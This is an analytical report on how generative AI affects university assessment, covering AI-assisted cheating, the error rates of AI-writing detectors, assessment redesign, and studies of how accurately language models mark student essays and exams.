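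Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI. Topaz and Bahl are more cautious. The scores would look much the same if the final had tested different skills, and they can't be used to work out who cheated or how many did. The answers are better evidence, since many students gave the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced when Serrano tried the question. Many of these students probably used AI, but some study partners also submitted almost identical papers, so some of the help may have come from other people.

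### From script to certificate

A university that awards a degree partly on unsupervised exams relies on the steps Michael Kane described, from script to grade, from grade to ability and from ability to degree. AI-written scripts need not affect the first step. The markers at Reading gave high grades to answers that, for the most part, probably deserved them. The second step fails because a good script is evidence of a student's ability only if the student wrote it. The last step may be sensible, since people who have mastered psychology should get psychology degrees, but the university no longer knows which students have mastered it.

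AI-written scripts also harm honest students, by making their grades weaker evidence of good work. Suppose 1,000 students submit scripts, 200 of them written by a model. A quarter of the 800 honest scripts earn a first, and so do 60 per cent of the AI-written ones. That makes 200 honest firsts and 120 AI-written ones, so 38 per cent of the firsts are for AI-written scripts. An employer cannot tell which firsts are honest, and so has reason to trust all of them less.

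### If working with AI is the skill

One objection is that graduates will use AI at work, so universities should test how well students use it. Scarfe and colleagues themselves expect a "new normal" in which realistic assessments include AI. Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) reports a provost's view that exams without technology are a poor test of students' skills. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has published a resource on the capabilities students need where AI is part of their work.

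If a grade is meant to show that a student can produce a good market analysis with AI, using AI is not cheating, but the grade still has to measure something the student contributed. At the University of Reading, pasting in the question was enough to get a good mark, so the same exam with AI allowed would have measured little that students contributed. A better test might give students a flawed AI analysis and new data, and grade how well they find and fix the mistakes. Even then, without supervision, someone else could do the work.

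Students also need some abilities that don't depend on AI. A paramedic may have no time to consult a chatbot, and someone who has never learned statistics will struggle to notice when a model uses the wrong test. Most degrees therefore need to assess what students can do both with AI and without it, and to state which of these each grade describes.

### What a detector would have to do

Universities could instead try to find the AI-written scripts. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of the 200 in the example. It finds 160 and misses 40. If it also gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of honest scripts, it wrongly flags 8 students, and at 5 per cent it wrongly flags 40. The share of accused students who are innocent also depends on how common AI-written scripts are:

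| AI-written scripts in 1,000 | False alarm rate | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged students who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 160 | 8 | 5% |
| 200 | 5% | 160 | 40 | 20% |
| 20 | 1% | 16 | about 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |

False alarms also add up over a degree. If the errors were independent, a student who honestly writes 30 assignments would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and a 79 per cent chance at a rate of 5 per cent.

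If a university cancelled every script this detector flagged, the AI-written share of firsts would fall from 38 to about 11 per cent. But students can edit a script until the detector no longer flags it. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test of 14 detectors in which about half of AI-generated texts went undetected after someone edited or machine-paraphrased them. If the detector in the example caught only half of the AI scripts, 23 per cent of the remaining firsts would be AI-written.

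Detectors have improved. In a 2026 comparison of four of them on 160 documents, false alarms were rare and one tool did well even on disguised text. The researchers still advised against using a detector as the only evidence in important decisions. False alarm rates can also differ greatly between groups, which an average doesn't show. In another 2023 study that Topaz and Bahl describe, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of English-test essays by non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth graders. Two detectors can also give the same text very different scores. *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans* (2026) ran two popular ones on 36 student submissions, and the scores differed by 26 percentage points on average and by up to 80.

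A student whose work is correctly flagged as AI-written may not have broken a rule. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, found AI writing in more than half of Australian university assignments, but University of Technology Sydney's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (2026) points out that a high score could reflect use that the student disclosed. Even a perfect detector would show only where the wording came from, so a student who rewrote every sentence of a model's argument could go undetected. If the university cancels a flagged exam script, it also has no evidence from that exam of what the student can do.

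### Accusations at Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says that investigators dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

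These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90 per cent of referrals concerned AI, at most 10 per cent could have ended as confirmed breaches of other kinds. If those other breaches made up half of all confirmed breaches, at most 20 per cent of referrals were confirmed. A quarter were dismissed, which leaves more than half neither confirmed nor dismissed. Either the 90 per cent figure is too high, or many cases remained open, ended in some other way or changed category during the investigation. The share of accused students who were innocent is therefore unknown. The dismissed quarter is not a good estimate of it, because investigators may dismiss a case against a guilty student for lack of proof.

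The harm to individual students is clearer. A nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this was part of the reason she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student had to respond to a report that flagged 84 per cent of an essay as AI-written. Integrity officers asked students for notes and internet search histories, so students had to prove their innocence. The university says it has ended this practice.

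The university had advised staff to use Turnitin's AI indicator with caution, and says it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the indicator alone. But emails and documents that Bergin describes indicate that it regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. The university stopped using the tool in March 2025 after finding it ineffective.

### Rules and goodwill

| Remedy | How it supports the grade | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
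|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on permitted use | Students choose to comply | Cheap to run, but honest students may lose out | Surveys suggest bans reduce AI use without ending it |
| Supervised exams | Students have little chance to use AI | Staff, rooms and a narrower range of tasks | Scores tend to be lower under supervision |
| Oral questioning | Students must explain the work | Staff time for every student | Mostly accounts of practice |
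| Separate secure and open tasks | Certification rests on secure tasks | Redesigning whole degrees | Several universities are adopting it, but results are lacking |

Many universities label assignments like traffic lights, with red for no AI, amber for some and green for free use. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, argue that such labels communicate rules without changing how the assessment works. They call this kind of change discursive because it depends on students knowing, understanding and choosing to follow the rules, such as a rule that AI may be used only for planning an essay. Structural changes alter the task itself, for example by having students write part of the essay in a supervised class.

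SARUA's *Assessment needs serious rethinking*, which summarises the argument, calls the danger of a discursive change an "enforcement illusion", in which staff may believe they have controlled AI use when they have only described what they want. Rules can still influence students, as the lower use at colleges with bans suggests. But a grade is supposed to assess a particular student, and a teacher cannot tell which students complied. The midterm at Brown depended on a rule of this kind, its ban on notes.

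### Supervised exams and oral questioning

Supervision does much more to establish who did the work. Topaz and Bahl cite a study of 648 online students in which average exam scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower after webcam supervision began. Less cheating probably explains some of the difference, but stress may explain some too. Princeton cut its scheduled take-home finals from 168 in spring 2025 to 49 in spring 2026.

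telescoper (2026), in *Universities and AI*, wants universities to stop counting any unsupervised coursework towards a degree. This would largely solve the authorship problem, but could create another that Messick described, in which a test covers too little of the ability. Nobody can research a dissertation in three hours. In response to the Office for Students' call for robust assessment, Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities need not scrap coursework or return to traditional exams. Coursework can still help students learn even if it is poor evidence for certifying them.

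Supervised exams are not fully secure either. Kumar (2026), in *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here’s How to Save It*, relays a student's account that many classmates consulted ChatGPT on their phones during a test in a large lecture hall. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, mentions calculators with hidden cameras.

Oral questioning lets students write a long piece of work at home and then explain it. Some business schools are reviving it, according to Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026). Oral questioning tests understanding more than authorship, so a student who had a model write a report and then studied it carefully could do well. That is acceptable if the course teaches the subject, but not if it teaches writing. In a live conversation, unlike in the conference videos, examiners can ask unexpected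 questions.

Oral assessment takes a lot of time. Ten minutes with each of the 295 students in Reading's largest module would take one examiner about 49 hours. Examiners also see and hear the students they are grading, so students lose the protection against bias that anonymous marking provides. Nervous students may do worse than they should.

### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney tries to keep coursework without relying on it to certify students. Its *Assessment feedback framework* divides assessments into two lanes. Lane 1 is secure: students work in person under supervision, with AI either forbidden or controlled. Lane 2 is open and unsupervised, and students may use AI and other resources as they learn. Teachers may not ban or restrict AI in open tasks, because they could not enforce the restriction. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report a similar model at the University of Bath,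 and the University of New England planned to introduce one in 2026.

How well this works depends on how a university combines the marks. If a course weighted both lanes equally, a student who scored 90 on open work and 30 in the supervised exam would average 60 and pass. Requiring students to pass the exam would prevent this. But a student who scored 90 on open work and 50 in the exam would still average 70, so the grade could exaggerate their ability even though they deserved to pass.

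Lodge, Bearman and colleagues (2025) wrote *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence*, which TEQSA commissioned as guidance on choices like these. They call it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. They recommend allowing AI within defined limits, designing tasks in which its use makes no difference to what students must demonstrate, or supervising students directly. They warn that allowing any AI use usually amounts to allowing it for the whole task.

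The guidance sets out several ways to organise secure assessment. A university can put at least one secure task in every subject and fail students who do not pass it. This is quick to introduce, but it depends on dozens of teachers each designing a secure task. A university can instead spread fewer secure tasks across the whole degree. That could eventually mean less work, but it requires teachers to coordinate and suits fixed professional degrees better than those in which students choose most of their subjects. A university can also combine the two approaches. Lodge and colleagues warn against falling back on timed exams out of habit, because these can worsen inequalities and reduce the variety of assessment.

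Sydney's model, the guidance and *Talk is cheap* all favour redesign over detection, but they are not independent. Danny Liu helped to develop Sydney's model, and both he and Phillip Dawson co-wrote the guidance and *Talk is cheap*. Their argument is strong given its premises, but it would be more convincing with evidence that grades from redesigned degrees predict what graduates can do.

Carrigan (2026) has some sympathy with the argument but worries that structural change is so slow, and universities so short of money, that trust in degrees could collapse first. Change has been slow at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), which will not require secure assessment of what each degree is meant to teach until January 2027. A student who began a three-year degree there in early 2024 and finished on time will have graduated by then.

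## Marking student work with language models

Supervised exams and oral questioning give better evidence of what a student can do than unsupervised work, but they take up staff time, and so does marking. A language model can mark an essay in seconds, but its mark can be wrong. Automated marking can therefore make a grade weaker evidence of a student's ability, even when the student certainly wrote the essay.

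### Drafting feedback and deciding grades

A teacher who asks a model to suggest comments can still read the work and choose the mark. Fewer teachers use one for grading. For *The AI Challenge*, Watson and Rainie (2026) surveyed 1,057 teachers at American colleges and universities in autumn 2025. Nineteen per cent used AI at least a little for feedback on papers and projects, and 11 per cent used it at least a little for grading, including 2 per cent who used it a lot. The sample was not random, and some users may not have reported it, since 71 per cent of respondents thought that a teacher who grades essays with AI is cheating.

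The University of British Columbia (UBC) surveyed its teachers in early 2026. Of the 288 who used AI for teaching, 18 per cent used it to draft feedback and 7 per cent to grade. An international OECD survey found that about a third of school teachers used AI for work in 2024. Euronews (2025) reports that 31 per cent of those users had it write feedback or messages to parents, and 26 per cent had it assess or mark work. The table converts these figures into shares of all the teachers surveyed.

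| Survey | Feedback | Grading or marking |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Rainie, American colleges, 2025 | 19% | 11% |
| UBC, 2026 | about 11% | about 4% |
| OECD, school teachers, 2024 | about 10%, including messages to parents | about 9% |

Surveys that count any use of AI in teaching give much higher figures. The Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) found that 77 per cent of university teachers used it, up from 61 per cent a year earlier, but listed feedback on student work last among seven common uses.

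None of these surveys shows how many teachers mark with AI against their institution's rules. The 2025 survey of 214 university teachers avoided direct questions and was designed to find gaps between rules and practice. For assessment, however, it measured whether teachers who were skilled with AI, saw benefits in it and trusted their ability to detect it would fully allow it in exams, which doesn't show whether they use it to mark.

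Anthropic (2025) analysed about 74,000 conversations with Claude from accounts with university email addresses, filtered for tasks specific to educators. About 7 per cent concerned assessing students. In 48.9 per cent of grading-related conversations, or about 3 per cent of all the conversations, the teacher mostly handed the task over instead of working on it with Claude. The grading category includes writing feedback as well as grading with a rubric. The records came from May and June, when many universities do a lot of marking, and they don't show how many of Claude's marks became final grades.

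### From rubric to mark

A teacher marking with a general-purpose model sends it the question, the student's answer and usually a rubric, which describes what earns each mark. The teacher can add marked sample scripts so that the model can imitate the local standard. The model may give a single overall mark, mark each criterion separately, or choose a grade band and then a mark within it. Developers can also train a model further on a large set of marked scripts, but a teacher with a chatbot rarely has the means to do this.

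A model will justify a mark if the teacher asks, but the justification may not reflect how it arrived at the mark. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) tested this with software in which a model identifies what a question is meant to assess before marking the answer. When the researchers replaced these learning outcomes with random ones, any change in the model's agreement with a human marker could have been due to chance. The test used few questions, so it could have missed a real effect, but it suggests that a model can produce a reasonable mark even when the learning outcomes it is given are irrelevant.

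### A high score for a bad marker

Researchers usually compare a model's marks with a person's using quadratic weighted kappa (QWK):

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ ÷ Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Here i is the human mark and j is the model's. O is the share of scripts that received each pair of marks, and E is the share that would receive it if the model's marks were assigned to the scripts at random. Because the formula squares the gap between marks, an error of two marks counts four times as much as an error of one. A QWK of 1 means the marks are identical, and 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

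Suppose a person and a model each mark 100 scripts from 1 to 5, where 1 is a fail:

| Human mark | Number of scripts | Model's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 |

The model's mark is off by one on ten scripts, so the average squared gap is 0.1. Shuffling its marks at random among the scripts would give an average of 2.1. The QWK is therefore 1 − 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or about 0.95. Most researchers would consider that excellent, but the model passed every student who should have failed.

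Another model might mark the failing scripts correctly but give five of the 3s a 4 and another five a 2. Its QWK would be almost the same, at 0.96, but it would pass or fail every student correctly. Anyone who relies on the grades therefore needs to know which grades the errors affect as well as the average size of the errors.

### Psychology assignments at three universities

The strongest recent test of university marking shows this problem in real student work. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three English universities had already marked. They tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best version for each model, and tested it on the other 608. The table gives results for a weighted average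 of the three models' marks.

| University | Assignments | QWK | Average error, marks out of 100 | Same degree class as the human mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.61 | 5.2 | 63% |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.42 | 5.2 | 53% |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.34 | 8.3 | 35% |

Cambridge and Nottingham had the same average error but very different QWKs. Human marks were closer together at Nottingham, so an error of five marks there changes the students' ranking more. But Corsi and colleagues attribute only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan to the mix of grades, and the rest to the models being less accurate on work of similar standard. They could not tell whether the assignments, the students' writing or the local marking habits were responsible.

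Each assignment had only one official mark, so Corsi and colleagues could not measure how well the human markers agreed. They cite older studies of university marking, including one of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory units. The best single model's rank correlation was within that range at Cambridge (0.67) but below it at Nottingham (0.46) and Manchester Metropolitan (0.43). The comparison is rough because the older studies used different assignments and markers.

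The models' errors were largest for the weakest and strongest work. On average, they marked work 11.6 marks too high if people had given it less than 50, and 11.9 marks too low if people had given it a First (70 or more). They were nearly right for work in the low 60s. When people's marks for two assignments differed by ten, the models' marks differed by about three.

Part of this is a statistical effect that would appear with any second marker. Some of the highest human marks came from a marker who was being generous, and a second marker would tend to give the same work less. If two people's marks are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.47, a ten-mark gap in one person's marks corresponds to an average gap of 4.7 in the other's. The models shrank the gap further than that, and at every university their marks were also less spread out than the human marks. So the models probably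 do compress marks, though less than the raw errors suggest.

Telling the models not to bunch their marks in the middle did not improve any model's marking. Adding 3.9 marks to everything Claude marked raised its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement with human markers, from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut its average error from 7.4 to 6.7 marks. Stretching its marks to match the human spread raised the QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6 marks. A university that chose its marking software by QWK alone would therefore have picked the version with the larger average error.

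### Consistent errors

People who mark hundreds of essays get tired, and their standards can drift. Models could be more consistent. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, each model gave an assignment almost identical marks every time. But the least stable model put about 13 per cent of assignments in more than one degree class, presumably because a change of a mark or two can cross a boundary.

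*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier study of university essays, found weak agreement when models repeated their marking three times. Corsi and colleagues may have found more consistent marking because they used newer models, or because they set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum, which ordinary chatbots seldom allow. A teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot may therefore get less consistent marks than Corsi and colleagues did.

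Consistency also makes a mistake harder to notice, because marking the work again repeats the mistake. Using a different model is not much of a check either, since all three models erred in the same direction on 63 per cent of assignments, compared with the 19 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Averaging their marks was not reliably better than using the best single model. The models' marks agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with marks given by people.

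### Better results on school exams

Models did much better in a larger study of GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. For *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) collected 32,534 answers from mock exams. Two qualified examiners had marked each answer independently, so this study has a human baseline, which the university study lacks.

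| Subject | QWK between the two examiners | Average QWK between the best model and each examiner |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Maths | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Science | 0.69 | 0.74 |

A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other, because each examiner makes errors of their own and a marker who avoided those errors would be closer to both. If the examiners' errors are independent and similar in size, a marker who always gave the average mark of a large panel would have a QWK of about 0.79 with each English examiner, so 0.75 is very good by that standard.

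The GCSE questions are probably easier for a model to mark than psychology essays. A two-mark maths question might offer one mark for a correct method and one for the answer, whereas an essay can be good in many ways. The researchers also chose answers from across the full range of attainment, which tends to raise QWK for people and models alike. The English result rests on only eight questions. Fox and colleagues report how harsh each model was on average, but not whether it overmarked the weakest essays and undermarked the best. All three researchers work for Medly AI, whose mock exams supplied the answers.

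A model can also agree with an examiner more closely than human markers agree with each other, by learning that examiner's habits. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) trained models on 1,483 marks from a single examiner. On new answers, the best model reached a QWK of 0.73 with that examiner, while pairs of human markers reached between 0.50 and 0.59. The other two human markers had only the rubric. The model's score shows that it had learned to predict the examiner's marks, which may have been too harsh or too generous.

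### What earns the mark

Even perfect agreement with human markers would not make a grade valid. Williamson (2026) argues in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, that a marking system also needs evidence that its marks reflect the ability being tested. A model could match people's marks by responding to features that merely accompany good work, such as a wide vocabulary. Its scores would then depend on something irrelevant to the ability, which is one of the problems Messick described.

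Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, including its length, vocabulary, sentence structure and errors. These features and the university together explained 11 per cent of the variation in human marks, compared with 32 to 37 per cent for each model's marks. Human marks probably contain more random error, which no feature could predict. But even if 40 per cent of the variation in human marks were random, the same factors would explain less than a fifth of the rest.

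Longer, denser assignments tended to get higher marks from both people and models, which may be reasonable if they contained more evidence. Sentence complexity and readability are more worrying, because they helped predict the models' marks but had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

These correlations cannot show what caused a mark, but students may act on them anyway. If they learn that a model gives higher marks to elaborate sentences, they can ask a chatbot to write them. Such sentences will then become a weaker sign of good work, as polished prose may have in research papers. The university's earlier evidence of good agreement will be out of date, even though the model hasn't changed.

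Rewarding style could also disadvantage students who write in a second language. Corsi and colleagues cite research in which models' scores varied with the writer's first language, race and gender, though they did not compare marks by language background themselves. Models can infer these traits from the text, and the bias was strongest when they inferred them correctly. Removing students' names therefore does not make machine marking anonymous in the way universities intend.

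The study also did not test whether models favour AI-written text. Its results give some reason to worry that they might, since chatbots can easily produce polished prose.

### Faster marks and more feedback

The practical case for automated marking is strong. If an essay takes 20 minutes to mark, 300 essays take 100 hours. Fox and colleagues estimate that a model can mark 1,000 GCSE papers for between $1 and $120, and that the cheaper models often mark about as well as the expensive ones. Staff could use the time saved for oral questioning, which many courses cannot now fit in.

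The best use of language models in marking may be to give feedback on drafts. A teacher with 300 students cannot comment on three drafts from each, but a model can. If it misjudges a draft, the student can ignore the advice or ask the teacher, and the error never appears on a transcript. Compressed marks would still do some harm, because a student whose draft deserves 45 might see 57 and stop revising. Giving comments without a predicted mark would be safer.

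Models can also be used to check human marking. If a person and a model disagree widely about a script, a second person can review it. This should work well for exams like the GCSE mocks. For the psychology assignments, compression of the model's marks would cause many false alarms. If a person correctly gave an essay 78 and the model gave it 64, the essay would be reviewed unnecessarily.

The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, a statement from a professional body that promotes assessment technology, describes a project in which a model marks answers first and passes them to a person when its confidence is low. It reports over 91 per cent agreement with moderated marks across tens of thousands of answers. This approach could save a lot of work, but only if low confidence identifies the answers the model marks wrongly. Corsi and colleagues asked their models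 to state their confidence and found the responses uninformative. Developers would need to test a better measure on the kind of work they mark, and to report which answers the model marked differently from the moderators.

Human checking also reduces the time saved. A teacher who reads every essay properly saves little, and one who only glances at the model's marks is in effect letting it decide the grades. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Checking a random sample of scripts would show how common marking errors are, but would not correct those in the rest.

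### Rules and appeals

Exam boards in England may not let AI alone decide a mark. Ofqual (2024) told them this in September 2023, partly because its rules require human judgement and because bias, errors or unexplained marks could be unfair to students. It does see a role for AI in checking human marking. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, explains in its notice *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person, and that the ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

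Ofqual updated its AI policy in July 2026 to put more emphasis on innovation and growth, but said its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) confirms that examiners still mark all written GCSE and A level exams.

Ofqual does not regulate university degrees, so universities set their own rules on marking. Guidance is also patchy in the United States, where 48 per cent of teachers in Watson and Rainie's survey said their institution had written guidelines on AI in teaching and learning, though these may not cover grading. Corsi and colleagues recommend that universities considering machine marking test it on their own assignments, and repeat the test whenever the model changes. Their results support this, since a successful trial at Cambridge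 would have revealed little about how well machine marking worked at Manchester Metropolitan.

A student who disputes an exam mark in England can ask for a second human review. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker. He also said that students should be able to ask why they received a particular mark. A model can always give an explanation, but it may not be the real reason for the mark. The same model would probably give the same mark again, and a different model might share its errors, so a fair review would need a person to mark the work afresh.

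University students usually have narrower rights. British universities generally allow appeals over procedural errors, bias or undisclosed illness, but not over academic judgement, on the principle that a qualified person has assessed the work. That principle is hard to defend if the mark came from a model and nobody qualified read the essay. A university that uses models to grade should tell students so and let them ask for a human mark without first proving that something went wrong.

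Appeals would still correct only some of the errors, because students have good reason to contest a First marked down to 60 but not a 40 marked up to 52. If the models behaved as they did in the psychology study, appeals would restore some of the lost Firsts but leave nearly all of the undeserved passes in place.
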